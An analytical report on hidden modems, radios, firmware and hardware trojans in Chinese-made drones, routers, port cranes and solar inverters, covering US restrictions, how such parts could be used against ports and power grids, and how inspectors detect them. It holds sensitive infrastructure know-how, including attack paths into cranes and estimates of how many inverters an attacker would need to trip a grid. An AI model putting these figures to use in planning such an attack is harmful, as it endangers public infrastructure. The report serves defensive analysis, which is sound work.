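Existing DJI models may face further restrictions. In July 2026, the FCC (2026) proposed stopping imports and sales of foreign-made drones that it had already approved but now considers "military-grade". One criterion is LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. The proposal would cover the Air 3S, according to Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026). OnDefend found no hidden transmitter in the Air 3S, but the model could still be barred from sale in the United States because it has LiDAR, which DJI advertises.

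### Power that lasts after delivery

Officials rarely set out the case against routers and drones in full, but the strongest argument is about firmware updates. These devices need updates, if only to close security holes, and they normally accept any that the manufacturer approves. If the Chinese government can compel the manufacturer, it may be able to change what a device does years after the buyer inspected it, and a test on delivery cannot rule that out.

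Some of the government's rules fit this reasoning. On the router exemption form, applicants provide a full bill of materials and also state who is responsible for software updates. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected, First-Of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), the drone restrictions would apply to DJI even if it moved production to the United States. That would make little sense if the government worried only about parts added in Chinese factories.

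Manufacturers have changed products after selling them. Deye's shutdown of its inverters is the most dramatic example in this report. DJI also removed a restriction that stopped its drones from flying over airports and military bases, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Both cases show how much a manufacturer can change without touching the hardware, though neither shows that Beijing gave an order.

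The usual technical safeguards don't remove this power. TP-Link says in *Our Security Commitment* that it signs its software so that a device can check that an update is genuine. Signing helps block fake updates from criminals, but it wouldn't stop a harmful update from TP-Link itself, which would carry a valid signature. The company also says that it creates a software bill of materials for every product to enable outside audits, but an audit can't cover a version that doesn't exist yet.

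The Interior Department tried a stricter approach with DJI's Government Edition in 2019. It approved two models for non-sensitive work, banned over-the-air updates, and allowed new firmware only after the drone had been tested again. These rules were hard to enforce. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested a government-edition drone in 2020, the drone connected to DJI's commercial servers and downloaded firmware meant for a different edition. DJI fixed this with more software updates, and Booz Allen no longer considered it a vulnerability.

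Repeated testing is possible but slow. OnDefend recommends a new test for every major firmware release, which normally means a few times a year. Its first audit took almost five months, though later tests would probably go faster because the testers would already know the hardware. An owner would still have to hold back each update until the test was finished, including updates that fix flaws hackers are already using.

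Many TP-Link routers can run OpenWrt, free firmware that volunteers maintain and anyone can inspect. Owners who switch to it get updates from the OpenWrt project instead of TP-Link, but they have to install them by hand and still depend on TP-Link's hardware. Most people have no equally simple option, and an internet provider may control the updates on a router it rents out.

Inspecting the hardware is still worthwhile, because firmware can only use parts the device has. An update can't give a drone a cellular connection if the drone has no cellular modem. Inspection helps much less with a router, because its declared parts already give it access to the internet and to everything the household sends through it.

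The argument about updates applies to every manufacturer, so a Chinese buyer could say the same about an American router. To treat TP-Link or DJI differently, officials have to rely on a judgement about Chinese law and Beijing's intentions, which no test of a device can confirm or refute. This makes the suspicion reasonable but almost impossible for a company to disprove.

US policy still lets manufacturers update devices that Americans already own. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) allows foreign-made drones and routers approved before the bans to keep receiving, until at least January 1, 2029, updates that protect consumers. Many of these updates do not require a filing with the FCC. The FCC had good reason to allow the updates, because blocking them would have left known security holes open in millions of homes.

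## What could someone do through such a component?

A modem wired to a crane's spreader could let someone stop that crane from lifting containers. Closing a port would require access to many cranes. Straining a large power grid would require hundreds of thousands of home inverters, or well over a thousand large ones, all acting within seconds of each other. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an undisclosed component for any of these purposes.

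### From one spreader to a whole port

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command has published a hypothetical path for an attack on a Chinese-made crane. The attacker gets into the network, moves from one computer to the next, gains administrator rights, sets up a way to return, and steals information or disrupts the machinery. Most of this requires no hidden part, because the attacker could start by tricking an employee with a fraudulent email or by finding a badly configured login page. The Coast Guard expects only a more sophisticated attacker to come in through a cellular modem or a compromised supplier. A modem helps the attacker because it can lead directly to the machinery.

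Of the things an attacker might do, collecting usage data requires the least access. The modem needs a working mobile connection and a way to read data from the machine, but it doesn't need to send commands. An attacker could probably learn from the spreader alone how often the crane lifts, at what hours, and which parts are wearing out, though this information would be more useful for maintenance than for spying. To learn which containers are passing through the port, an attacker would also need access to the cameras that read container numbers.

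To stop one spreader, an attacker has to send commands as well as read data. The spreader modem came close to allowing this because it was connected to an HMI, but the attacker would still have needed a live mobile connection and control of the HMI. One crane would then be idle until technicians disconnected the modem or fitted another spreader. A large terminal could work around this, but a port with two cranes would lose half its capacity.

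To halt a port, an attacker would have to stop most of its cranes at once, but the HMI controlled only the spreader. The attacker would need a similar modem on every crane, or a route from one crane into the network that connects them. The weak passwords and poor network separation that the Coast Guard's teams found could provide such a route. Once inside, even a fairly unskilled attacker could infect the ordinary computers that support the cranes with ransomware, which locks them until the victim pays. The Coast Guard thinks this could cause significant economic disruption.

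Making the machinery malfunction is harder. The attacker would have to tamper with the programmable logic controllers, whose programs differ from crane to crane. The Coast Guard notes that the controllers' configuration files are typically stored on vulnerable computers, where an intruder could study them. A company that configured the cranes might already have copies, which would save it much of this work with or without a hidden modem.

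A hidden modem therefore helps most in an attack on a single crane. To close a port, an attacker might do better with a stolen administrator password.

### How switching off inverters disturbs a grid

The FCC (2026) published a government finding in July that foreign firms could turn inverters off, use them to collect data, or help foreign governments with surveillance. projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban* quotes officials' warning that manufacturers might make inverters cut off solar power or add more of it, which could cause local voltage problems, damaged equipment "and possibly a power outage". The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) lists possible consequences ranging from localised disruptions to lengthy blackouts. The outcome would depend largely on how much power changed at once.

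The alternating current on a grid reverses direction repeatedly, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in the United States. This frequency holds steady as long as generators supply as much power as customers use. If a large amount of generation suddenly disappears, the remaining power stations cannot make up for it instantly. The missing energy comes at first from their heavy spinning turbines and generators, which slow down as they give it up, so the frequency falls. It falls more slowly when more heavy machinery is spinning.

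Automatic controls then raise the output of other power stations and batteries. According to the *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* by Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, these controls should stop the fall in frequency within about six seconds and steady it within a minute. Operators should restore the balance within 15 minutes.

If the frequency falls too far, automatic switches disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Generators may also disconnect to avoid damage, which removes more power. European standards, for example, require solar inverters to disconnect below 47.5 hertz. A fault in a small part of the supply can spread this way into a blackout.

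The speed of a shutdown matters as much as the amount of power lost. If someone switched off the same inverters gradually over an afternoon, operators could replace the power much as they do every day at sunset.

### How many inverters would it take?

Grid operators in continental Europe have long kept enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), which the Italian energy regulator ARERA (2025) describes as the worst combination of outages that operators expected. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the solar trade body SolarPower Europe, uses the same threshold and rates the impact of an attack on less than 3 GW as "insignificant".

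A home inverter might deliver 10 kilowatts, so an attacker would have to stop 300,000 of them almost simultaneously to remove 3 GW (3 million kilowatts) of power.

The United States has similar thresholds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the size of the sudden loss that each main grid must withstand, usually the sum of the two largest losses that single faults could cause. The table uses the American values from NERC's *Procedure for ERO Support of Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Standard* (2019). NERC has since changed some of its criteria, according to its *BAL-003-2 Frequency Response Obligation Allocation and Minimum Frequency Bias Settings* (2024), but Texas RE still used the same Texas value for 2025.

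| Grid | Sudden loss it plans for | Home inverters (10 kilowatts) | Large inverters (2 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 3,000 megawatts | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| Eastern United States and Canada | 3,209 megawatts | about 321,000 | about 1,600 |
| Western United States and Canada | 2,850 megawatts | 285,000 | about 1,400 |
| Texas | 2,750 megawatts | 275,000 | about 1,400 |

The last column is based on Texas solar farms, where 12,609 inverters accounted for 25,821 megawatts in 2025, or about 2 megawatts each. An attacker who could reach large solar farms would therefore need far fewer devices than one who could reach only homes.

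All these numbers are for inverters at full output, but an attacker can remove only the power an inverter is delivering. At half output, removing 3 GW would take 600,000 home inverters. If only 70% of the targeted inverters responded, the attacker would have to target about 860,000. Solar panels deliver nothing at night, though an inverter with a battery might still deliver power.

Europe and the United Kingdom have over 10 million solar installations, according to SolarPower Europe's *NCCS Gap Analysis* (2025), so 300,000 would be only about 3%. But nobody could realistically tamper with that many one at a time. An attacker would need a part or firmware that a manufacturer ships as standard, or access to a server that controls a whole fleet.

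Even then, losing 3 GW would probably not cause a blackout, because these grids are built to withstand a loss of roughly that size. In 2023, two French nuclear power plants shut down at once and Europe lost 2.66 GW. According to DNV, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which automatic switches start disconnecting customers.

Texas seems to have a similar margin. In the disturbances that Texas RE analysed for 2025, the frequency initially fell by an average of 0.1 hertz for every 1,043 megawatts lost. At that rate, losing 2,750 megawatts would lower it to about 59.74 hertz, well above the required minimum of 59.3. The margin would be smaller when little heavy machinery was spinning, which can happen on sunny days, when solar inverters are also delivering the most power.

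DNV estimates that a sudden loss of about 10 GW, the full output of a million home inverters, would most likely set off a cascade of further failures. The estimate is rough, and DNV notes that the real threshold probably varies across the grid and needs more research. European operators used to size their reserve by a fixed 3 GW rule, but since December 2025 they have used a method based on the probability of different losses, according to the *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The 3 GW figure is still a good guide to the scale of attack that would matter.

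### Disturbing the voltage instead

DNV's simulations suggest that an attacker might do more harm by disturbing the voltage than by switching inverters off. Inverters can supply reactive power, which raises the voltage nearby, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. If many inverters suddenly switched from one to the other, the voltage could swing fast enough to trip the protective equipment of larger generators. Voltage also varies more locally than frequency, so an attacker might need fewer inverters if they were close together.

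It is unclear how well existing controls would counteract such swings. DNV left the detailed results out of the public version of its study because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how many inverters the attack would require.

DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) cites Spain's 2025 blackout as evidence that voltage instability can trigger major grid failures. It reports that experts think someone could exploit Chinese-made inverters to disrupt the supply in particular regions, but probably couldn't use them to black out all of Europe. This seems sensible, because an attacker would have to control a lot of generation to threaten the whole continent.

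### What a hidden radio adds to the cloud connection

Manufacturers rarely need a hidden radio to reach home inverters, because most home inverters already connect to the manufacturer's cloud service. DNV assumed that 70% of small installations in Europe were online but thought the true share was over 90%.

Using the 70% figure, DNV's study for SolarPower Europe found that over a dozen manufacturers could each control well over 3 GW. Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023, so it might reach about 80 GW. The German manufacturer SMA shipped 30 GW and might reach about 21 GW. Both figures exceed DNV's estimate for a cascade, but they probably overstate actual control, because DNV assumed that anyone with remote access could also change an inverter's settings and software. Many brands restrict this.

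An outsider might be able to take over such a connection without the manufacturer's help. Solarman, an independent cloud service for managing solar installations, has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws that let them take over any account on it. DNV's testers sometimes found home and commercial inverters sending data to the cloud with no protection. In PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, Uri Sadot, who leads SolarPower Europe's work on digitisation, said researchers had shown in 2025 how easily attackers could compromise solar systems.

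DNV compared the ways of reaching inverters by scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, then multiplying the three scores. It counted a result of 10 to 24 as medium risk and 25 to 39 as high.

| Way of reaching the inverters | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the inverter, intentional or not | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Hijacked access of an installer or other third party | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
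| Hijacked access of the manufacturer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| The manufacturer's own access, with its cooperation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

These totals are rough judgements, and DNV treats risks within the same band as equivalent. The separate scores are more informative. The manufacturer's access scores highest for impact and ease but lowest for likelihood, a score DNV reserves for an attack that has no precedent and "could be seen as a declaration of war". The backdoor scores lower for impact, and DNV considered mass exploitation unlikely because nobody had seen it in the energy industry. Its testers had found no direct evidence of an intentional backdoor in a solar inverter, though they knew manufacturers often add cellular connections to industrial equipment without documenting them well.

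A hidden radio would be most useful to an attacker where the owner has blocked the manufacturer's ordinary connection, which is most common at large solar farms. According to DNV, manufacturers usually have no direct access to these farms once they are running, and the operator's control system checks the commands going in and out. DNV often found that solar farm networks had no internal barriers, so an inverter with a radio might be able to reach its neighbours, and the attacker might not need a radio in every one.

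A radio could also serve as a backup connection. If a government blocked a manufacturer's servers during a crisis, inverters that depended on them would lose their cloud connection, but a hidden cellular link could keep working.

But the manufacturer, if willing to help, could do serious damage without a radio. It still supplies firmware to large solar farms, and DNV warns that malicious firmware could wait for a set date or particular grid conditions, so it would need no connection on the day of the attack. A radio would let the attacker choose the moment, call the attack off or check which inverters were still responding, which would be useful to a military planner.

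The US government's restrictions apply whether an inverter's connection is hidden or disclosed, wired or wireless. In a revised finding that the FCC (2026) published in August, the Department of War judged that inverters with wired connections pose the same unacceptable risks as those with wireless ones. It exempted inverters that cannot connect to the public grid because it expected their failures to have only local effects.

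### What would hold an attacker back?

One compromised inverter cannot endanger a large grid, and the Danish energy minister's figures suggest that a single solar farm cannot either. An inspector who finds one unexplained radio would need to know how many similar units are in use before calling the radio a danger to the grid.

Mobile carriers could also intervene by deactivating the hidden radios' SIM cards or blocking their traffic. They would first have to identify the cards, which could be harder if the cards were foreign, like the Romanian one in Ruter's bus. Cutting the links could prevent a future attack or a repeat of an earlier one. Carriers would probably be too slow to stop an attack already under way, because the grid's frequency would reach its lowest point within seconds. The attacker would also need mobile coverage, which may be poor in the remote areas where large solar farms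 are often built.

Cutting communications does not necessarily interrupt the power supply. When hackers attacked the wind turbine manufacturer Nordex in March 2022, the company immediately lost all its connections to wind farms, but the farms kept running because others operated them. PV Tech reports a similar result from an attack on Polish energy sites in the week after Christmas Eve. The local grid operator could no longer control the sites, but they stayed connected and power production was barely affected. Some German wind farms shut down after an attack on the satellite network they relied on, because they had no backup connection. An owner who plans to cut a suspicious link therefore needs to check first that the plant can run without it.

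Using hidden radios for a mass shutdown would also expose them. Investigators would take apart the inverters that had stopped, and owners in other countries would start examining theirs. The attacker could lose this access everywhere, the manufacturer could lose its foreign customers, and the victim might treat the shutdown as an act of war. The attacker would therefore probably save a mass shutdown for a conflict serious enough to justify these risks.

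This gives less protection against small or quiet uses. A manufacturer can act openly through its ordinary connection, as Deye did in 2024, if it thinks it can survive the complaints. A spreader that someone occasionally disables from abroad may just look like it needs repair. A modem that only reports usage data may work for years without giving the owner a reason to look for it.

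## How can a hidden component be found, and what can inspection miss?

An inspector can find a cellular modem by opening the equipment with a screwdriver and comparing the circuit board with an accurate parts list. A malicious change inside a chip is far harder to find, and the most direct way to look for one destroys the chip. An inspection also covers only the units examined, and it can't cover firmware that the manufacturer writes later.

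### Documents and teardowns

The cheapest method is to visually compare the machine with its contract and schematic and look for parts that neither document includes. This does no damage, needs little equipment, and can reveal a modem in a cabinet or an antenna nobody ordered. It misses anything inside a sealed unit, and it depends on accurate, detailed documents. If the schematic shows a control box only as an empty rectangle, an inspector can't use it to tell whether a modem inside the box belongs there.

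Certification does not yet provide a full inventory of an inverter's physical parts. The SunSpec Alliance, an industry body that writes communication standards for solar equipment, records the name and version of the firmware when it certifies a product. It also records a checksum, a number computed from the firmware file that changes if anyone alters the file. Manufacturers sign the documents under penalty of perjury. But the documents list only some of the physical parts, and SunSpec's *What Manufacturers Need to Know Now* (2026) says a full inventory would need a formal requirement for a hardware bill of materials.

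With such a list, engineers can take a unit apart and check every chip and module against it, as OnDefend did with DJI's drones. A teardown is the best way to find an added cellular modem, and it works whether or not the modem has power. It requires skilled labour and sometimes means losing the unit, since opening a weatherproof inverter can ruin the seal and void the warranty.

A teardown can miss a chip with a false label, because engineers normally identify chips by their markings. Electrical measurements can help, because an added part usually needs power and so connects to the board's power wiring, which changes how that wiring responds to signals of different frequencies. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes a way to detect such changes without opening any chips. Testers need a clean board for comparison, which may be hard to get if the manufacturer fits the same extra part to every board.

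### Listening for signals

The US Federal Highway Administration has advised scanning roadside inverters for unexpected communications, according to TimesLIVE. This relies on spectrum analysis, which measures the strength of radio signals at each frequency. Scanning does no damage and is quick enough to repeat at many sites. At a busy port, though, a crane's modem is hard to tell apart from the phones of people working nearby. A shielded room blocks most outside signals, but few owners have one that can hold a crane.

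A radio scan cannot detect a modem that is not transmitting. A cellular modem that is switched on and has a subscription normally contacts the mobile network periodically, so several days of monitoring would have a fair chance of catching it. But firmware can keep the modem off until a chosen date, or until the machine loses its ordinary internet connection. Testers can try to activate it by changing the clock, unplugging the network cable or simulating a mobile network in a shielded room. If they do not guess the right trigger, they detect nothing and may wrongly conclude that there is no radio. Opening the unit is more reliable because a modem is physically present even when it is off.

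Network sensors record traffic on the owner's wiring. They can reveal an inverter contacting an unfamiliar server or a controller receiving commands at three in the morning, and they can run for months without interrupting work. Someone has to review the recorded traffic, which may cost more than the sensors. What the sensors detect also depends on where they are placed, as the Coast Guard's crane missions showed, and they miss any data that leaves through a separate modem.

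Even a well-placed sensor may not help when someone misuses a normal feature, such as when an intruder logs in through a crane's maintenance software with a technician's password. A teardown would find only the expected parts. If each technician has a separate account, the owner can compare the logins with the repair schedule and investigate any login that has no matching repair. This check fails if the intruder waits for a real repair, or if the person misusing the feature works for the maintenance company.

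### X-rays and firmware

X-ray imaging shows the inner layers of a circuit board without cutting it open. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) says it can reveal missing or misaligned parts and fused or broken connections. It could also expose a component hidden between layers or under a larger chip, which visual inspection would miss. But the image shows only shapes, so a radio disabled in firmware looks the same as an active one. X-raying the much finer circuits inside a chip currently requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026).

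To learn what a part can do, testers have to read its firmware. They copy it from the device's memory and identify its functions, including those that have not yet run. CISA found the suspicious update routine in Contec's patient monitors this way. The work can take specialists weeks, and they sometimes have to remove a chip to read its memory. The analysis can fail if the manufacturer has encrypted the firmware. A cellular module also runs its own firmware, so testers who read only the main processor's memory can miss what the module does.

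AI is making this work cheaper. In *Introducing BinaryAudit*, the software company Quesma and Michał Kowalczyk, a specialist known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. Claude Opus 4.6 led the benchmark's initial ranking with a pass rate of 49%. In one check for false alarms, at least 16 models cleared a harmless program every time, at an average cost of one to 54 cents per run, according to Quesma, though a model that never reported a backdoor would also have passed. Stronger models have come out since, so the 49% probably understates what AI can do now.

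Manufacturers can also scramble their code to make it harder to analyse. A customer told the security company Quarkslab in early 2026 that AI had made this pointless. Quarkslab spent a couple of weeks asking AI agents to recover hidden text from programs with progressively stronger protection. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering or at Least Trying To* concludes that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

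Even a good firmware analysis applies only to the version the testers read. The owner can use a checksum to detect a later update, but not to tell whether the new version is harmful. A checksum reported by the device itself is also of little use, since malicious firmware could return the old one. Reading the memory directly avoids this problem but takes much more work than most owners will do after every update.

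### The ESP32 dispute

In March 2025, a dispute over the ESP32 chip showed how easily people can misread an undocumented function. The chip, made by the Shanghai company Espressif, provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and costs about €2. Espressif said in 2023 that it had sold a billion of them.

On March 6, the Spanish security company Tarlogic told a conference that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the chip, according to INCIBE's *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*. The commands can read and change the chip's memory and send Bluetooth messages that software cannot normally send. Tarlogic's announcement called them a backdoor that could let attackers impersonate devices and permanently infect phones, smart locks or medical equipment. Three days later, Tarlogic added a note that "hidden feature" was a more appropriate term, though the announcement's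 subheading still says "backdoor".

The argument depended on who could use the commands. Bluetooth software has an upper layer, the host, which handles tasks such as pairing and encryption, and a lower layer, the controller, which operates the radio. The host sends the controller commands from a standard set, and chipmakers add their own, often for finding faults. The 29 commands are among these additions. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, explains for Espressif that both layers usually run on the same ESP32. A program that can issue the commands is therefore already running on the chip with full privileges, and the commands don't let it do anything new. Nobody can trigger them by radio or over the internet without first exploiting some other flaw.

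Espressif had an interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert broadly agreed. Xeno Kovah of Dark Mentor, another security company, called such commands a common design pattern and pointed to chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments, as quoted in All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove 'Debug Commands' Anyway*. Anyone could obtain the chip code containing the commands, according to Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025), so it would have been a poor place to hide a tool for spying.

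Tarlogic's concern was still valid for one less common design, in which the ESP32 serves only as a radio for a separate main computer that sends it commands over a cable. An intruder who took over that computer could use the undocumented commands to alter the chip as well, and might stay hidden there after the owner cleaned the computer. heise online's *Undocumented commands tear security hole in ESP32 Bluetooth* gives the flaw's official severity as 6.8 out of 10, or medium. In May, Espressif released software that disables the commands and documented its remaining commands, according to its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025).

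Tarlogic found real commands that Espressif had not documented, but it was wrong to call them a backdoor, because the commands alone did not give anyone access. Readers could judge this only if they knew who could reach the commands and what that person would already control. The 2025 news reports about radios in solar inverters gave neither detail about the radios.

The ESP32, which combines Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, is also an example of the multipurpose chips that may explain some of the undocumented radios in inverters. A teardown will identify the chip, and its data sheet will list Bluetooth, but neither shows whether the product uses it. A radio scan can show that Bluetooth isn't transmitting during the scan, and firmware analysis can show whether the current version ever switches it on. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth can share an antenna because they use the same frequency band, so Bluetooth may still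 work even if an inspector finds no separate antenna for it. A buyer who wants no Bluetooth should ask for a chip without it.

### Changes inside a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. None of the reports about cranes or inverters has described one, and a spy who can add a €2 radio module has little reason to alter a chip instead. But a trojan could escape every method described so far, because the chip would have the right label and shape, and its firmware would be clean. Ordinary testing may also miss it if it activates only under a very rare condition.

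The most direct check is to photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips from different manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. Chip designers build logic from small standard circuits called cells, and the four chips had about 3.4 million in total. One team made ten changes to each chip's design files, and another team then had to find where the files and the real chip differed.

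The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, which destroyed it, and photographed what remained with an electron microscope. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the computer comparison took another two to five. The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* notes that at that scale, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. The searchers also wrongly flagged about 500 cells, a tiny fraction of the total but still a lot to check by eye.

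Of the ten changes per chip, four added a cell where the other file had only filler, and the searchers found all of these. The other six replaced one working cell with another. Dorschel and Walendy's team later reanalysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell.

| Chip generation | Replaced cells found, 2023 method | False alarms | Replaced cells found, 2026 method | False alarms |
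|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but it did badly on the 65-nanometre images because it mistook bright blemishes for vias. Using both methods would help, since they tend to fail on different images.

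The 2023 team picked its replacements at random, so its perfect score does not show how well the method would catch an attacker who chose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre chip that do different things but have identical via patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. In a computer design of a small processor, swapping two such cells gave every program full privileges. The researchers did not manufacture the chip, and this crude version would become obvious as soon as a program accessed memory that should have been off limits. A trojan that waited for a trigger would need more swaps.

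Chip designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells. Doing so increased the area of the 28-nanometre processor by only 0.013%. A port or utility cannot do this because it does not design the chips it buys, and it also lacks the design files that the comparison requires. Without those files, an examiner could compare two chips of the same model, but would miss a trojan present in both.

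Measuring a chip's power use can reveal a hardware trojan without damaging the chip, because even a dormant trojan adds circuitry that slightly changes how much current the chip draws. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) split recordings of this current into their component frequencies and trained an AI model to recognise the pattern a trojan produces. The model was right 92.3% of the time for active trojans and 89.6% for dormant ones, though results for dormant trojans ranged from 77% to 100% depending on the type. For three types that leak an encryption key by radio, the closest chip-level equivalent of a hidden transmitter, accuracy was between 83% and 89%.

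The test conditions were favourable. The researchers trained a separate model for each trojan, on recordings that included that trojan, so the test does not show whether the method would recognise an unfamiliar one. All the recordings for each trojan came from a single programmable chip at 25°C. Chips of the same type differ slightly, and when the researchers simulated large differences, accuracy on dormant trojans fell to about 80%.

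An accuracy of 90% would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90% of altered chips and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 chips of which 10 are altered, it would flag nine altered chips and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but not if some clean chips consistently look suspicious. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out that measurements from outside the chip are also worse at locating the extra circuitry. Confirming an alarm may therefore still require a microscope.

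Other detectors search a chip's design for trojans before the chip is made. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) tested three such detectors, trained on small public examples, on much larger designs containing harmless imitation trojans. One could not process the largest designs. The best was 49% to 70% accurate and could highlight part of the affected area, but not the exact trigger. High scores on small public designs are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a modern chip.

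### How many units must an inspector check?

Teardowns and microscopy are too slow to use on every unit, so inspectors have to rely on samples. Suppose a share p of a large number of units carries an implant, and inspectors choose n units at random. Each chosen unit has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean and the inspectors find nothing is (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of units carry an implant and inspectors check 30 at random, the chance that none of the 30 has one is 0.99^30, or 74%. They would need to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

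| Share of units with an implant | Chance that 30 units all miss it | Units needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 3% | 40% | 99 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, finding no implant in 30 units rules out, with 95% confidence, only implants present in more than about 9.5% of all units. The Department of Energy examined about 30 inverters, so even if it had chosen them at random and missed nothing, its result would not rule out a rarer implant.

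Sampling works better against an attack on a whole grid, because the attacker needs many devices. The 300,000 home inverters that could remove 3 gigawatts of power in Europe are about 3% of the installations there, so a random sample of 99 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a manufacturer puts the same part in every unit of a model, a good teardown of one unit is enough to find it.

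All these figures assume that the sample is random and that inspectors never miss an implant in a unit they check. Samples are seldom random, since inspectors tend to take what a dealer has in stock or an owner will lend. An attacker may also alter only part of a batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns. If the altered units all went to one military base, inspectors could buy thousands of units from ordinary shops without finding an altered one.

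Inspectors must check even more units if they sometimes miss an implant. If they recognise an implant only half the time, the chance of finding one in each unit falls from p to p/2. When 1% of units contain an implant, they then need to check 598 units instead of 299. If they use only a radio scan, they won't find implants that aren't transmitting, however many units they check.

Small fleets are easier to inspect in full. A port with ten cranes should check all of them, because if one has a hidden modem, a thorough check of five chosen at random will miss it half the time.

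## Does a hidden component show hostile intent?

A hidden modem does not by itself show hostile intent, because there are at least five possible explanations for it. Most of the published facts about the cranes, inverters and batteries fit more than one. There is good evidence that the Chinese government wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure, but most of it comes from a hacking campaign that exploited ordinary software flaws.

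### Five explanations and what they predict

Someone may have installed a hidden component to sabotage the machine in a conflict or to spy on its owner. The manufacturer may have wanted usage data. The component may be standard equipment that only customers elsewhere use, or it may be undocumented because somebody failed to update a drawing. Where modems turn up and what they do can help distinguish these explanations.

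| Explanation | Where modems would appear | What they would connect to | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage prepared for a conflict | On many machines, or at sites that matter in a war | Controls that can stop or damage the machine | Almost none until needed, except occasional check-ins |
| Espionage | Where valuable information passes, such as cameras or servers | Data, not necessarily controls | Regular outgoing data, probably to a disguised destination |
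| Commercial usage data | On parts that wear out or are under warranty | Sensors, or the computer that records their readings | Small, regular reports to the manufacturer or a supplier |
| Standard part for other customers | In every unit of the model, including those sold in China | Whatever the design provides, perhaps switched off | None, and probably no SIM card |
| Careless documentation | Anywhere, along with other errors in the same documents | Depends on the modem's purpose | Depends on the modem's purpose |

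Careless documentation can explain why a modem is missing from a drawing, but not why anyone installed it. The installation needs one of the other explanations, most naturally a commercial one.

The spreader modem's location fits the collection of usage data, since a spreader is heavily used and wears out. Its connection to an HMI with full control looks more like preparation for sabotage, but the HMI is also a convenient place to read how often the spreader has opened and closed. A careful engineer who wanted only those counts would have used a read-only link, though one in a hurry might have used the nearest free port.

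The modem in the other port's server room could have been for spying, because much of a port's data passes through its server room. Network engineers also put modems in server rooms so they can still reach the equipment when the main connection fails.

A plan to close American ports would need modems on most of their cranes. *Removing the Trojan Horse from America's ports* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) reports that by early 2024, Coast Guard teams had assessed nearly half of the Chinese-made cranes in US ports and searched them for malicious activity. Yet the House committees described crane modems at only one port. This is some evidence against a nationwide plan, though the teams may not have opened every cabinet and some findings may be classified.

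The radios in batteries reportedly came from several Chinese suppliers. If they were meant for sabotage, competing companies would have had to keep the same secret. A shared commercial practice or a common parts supplier would be a simpler explanation. But the Chinese government could have given each company the same order, so the involvement of several suppliers only modestly favours the innocent explanations.

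The components' communications traffic would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing between the explanations, but public evidence about it is the weakest. No published account of the components found in cranes, inverters or batteries gives the destination of any message.

### The case for suspicion

People who suspect hostile intent usually start with what the equipment can do. A modem wired to controls can let an outsider interfere with a machine, and Deye's shutdown of its inverters showed that a Chinese manufacturer can disable equipment abroad. They add that Chinese law lets the state demand a company's help, and that the Chinese state has already broken into American infrastructure.

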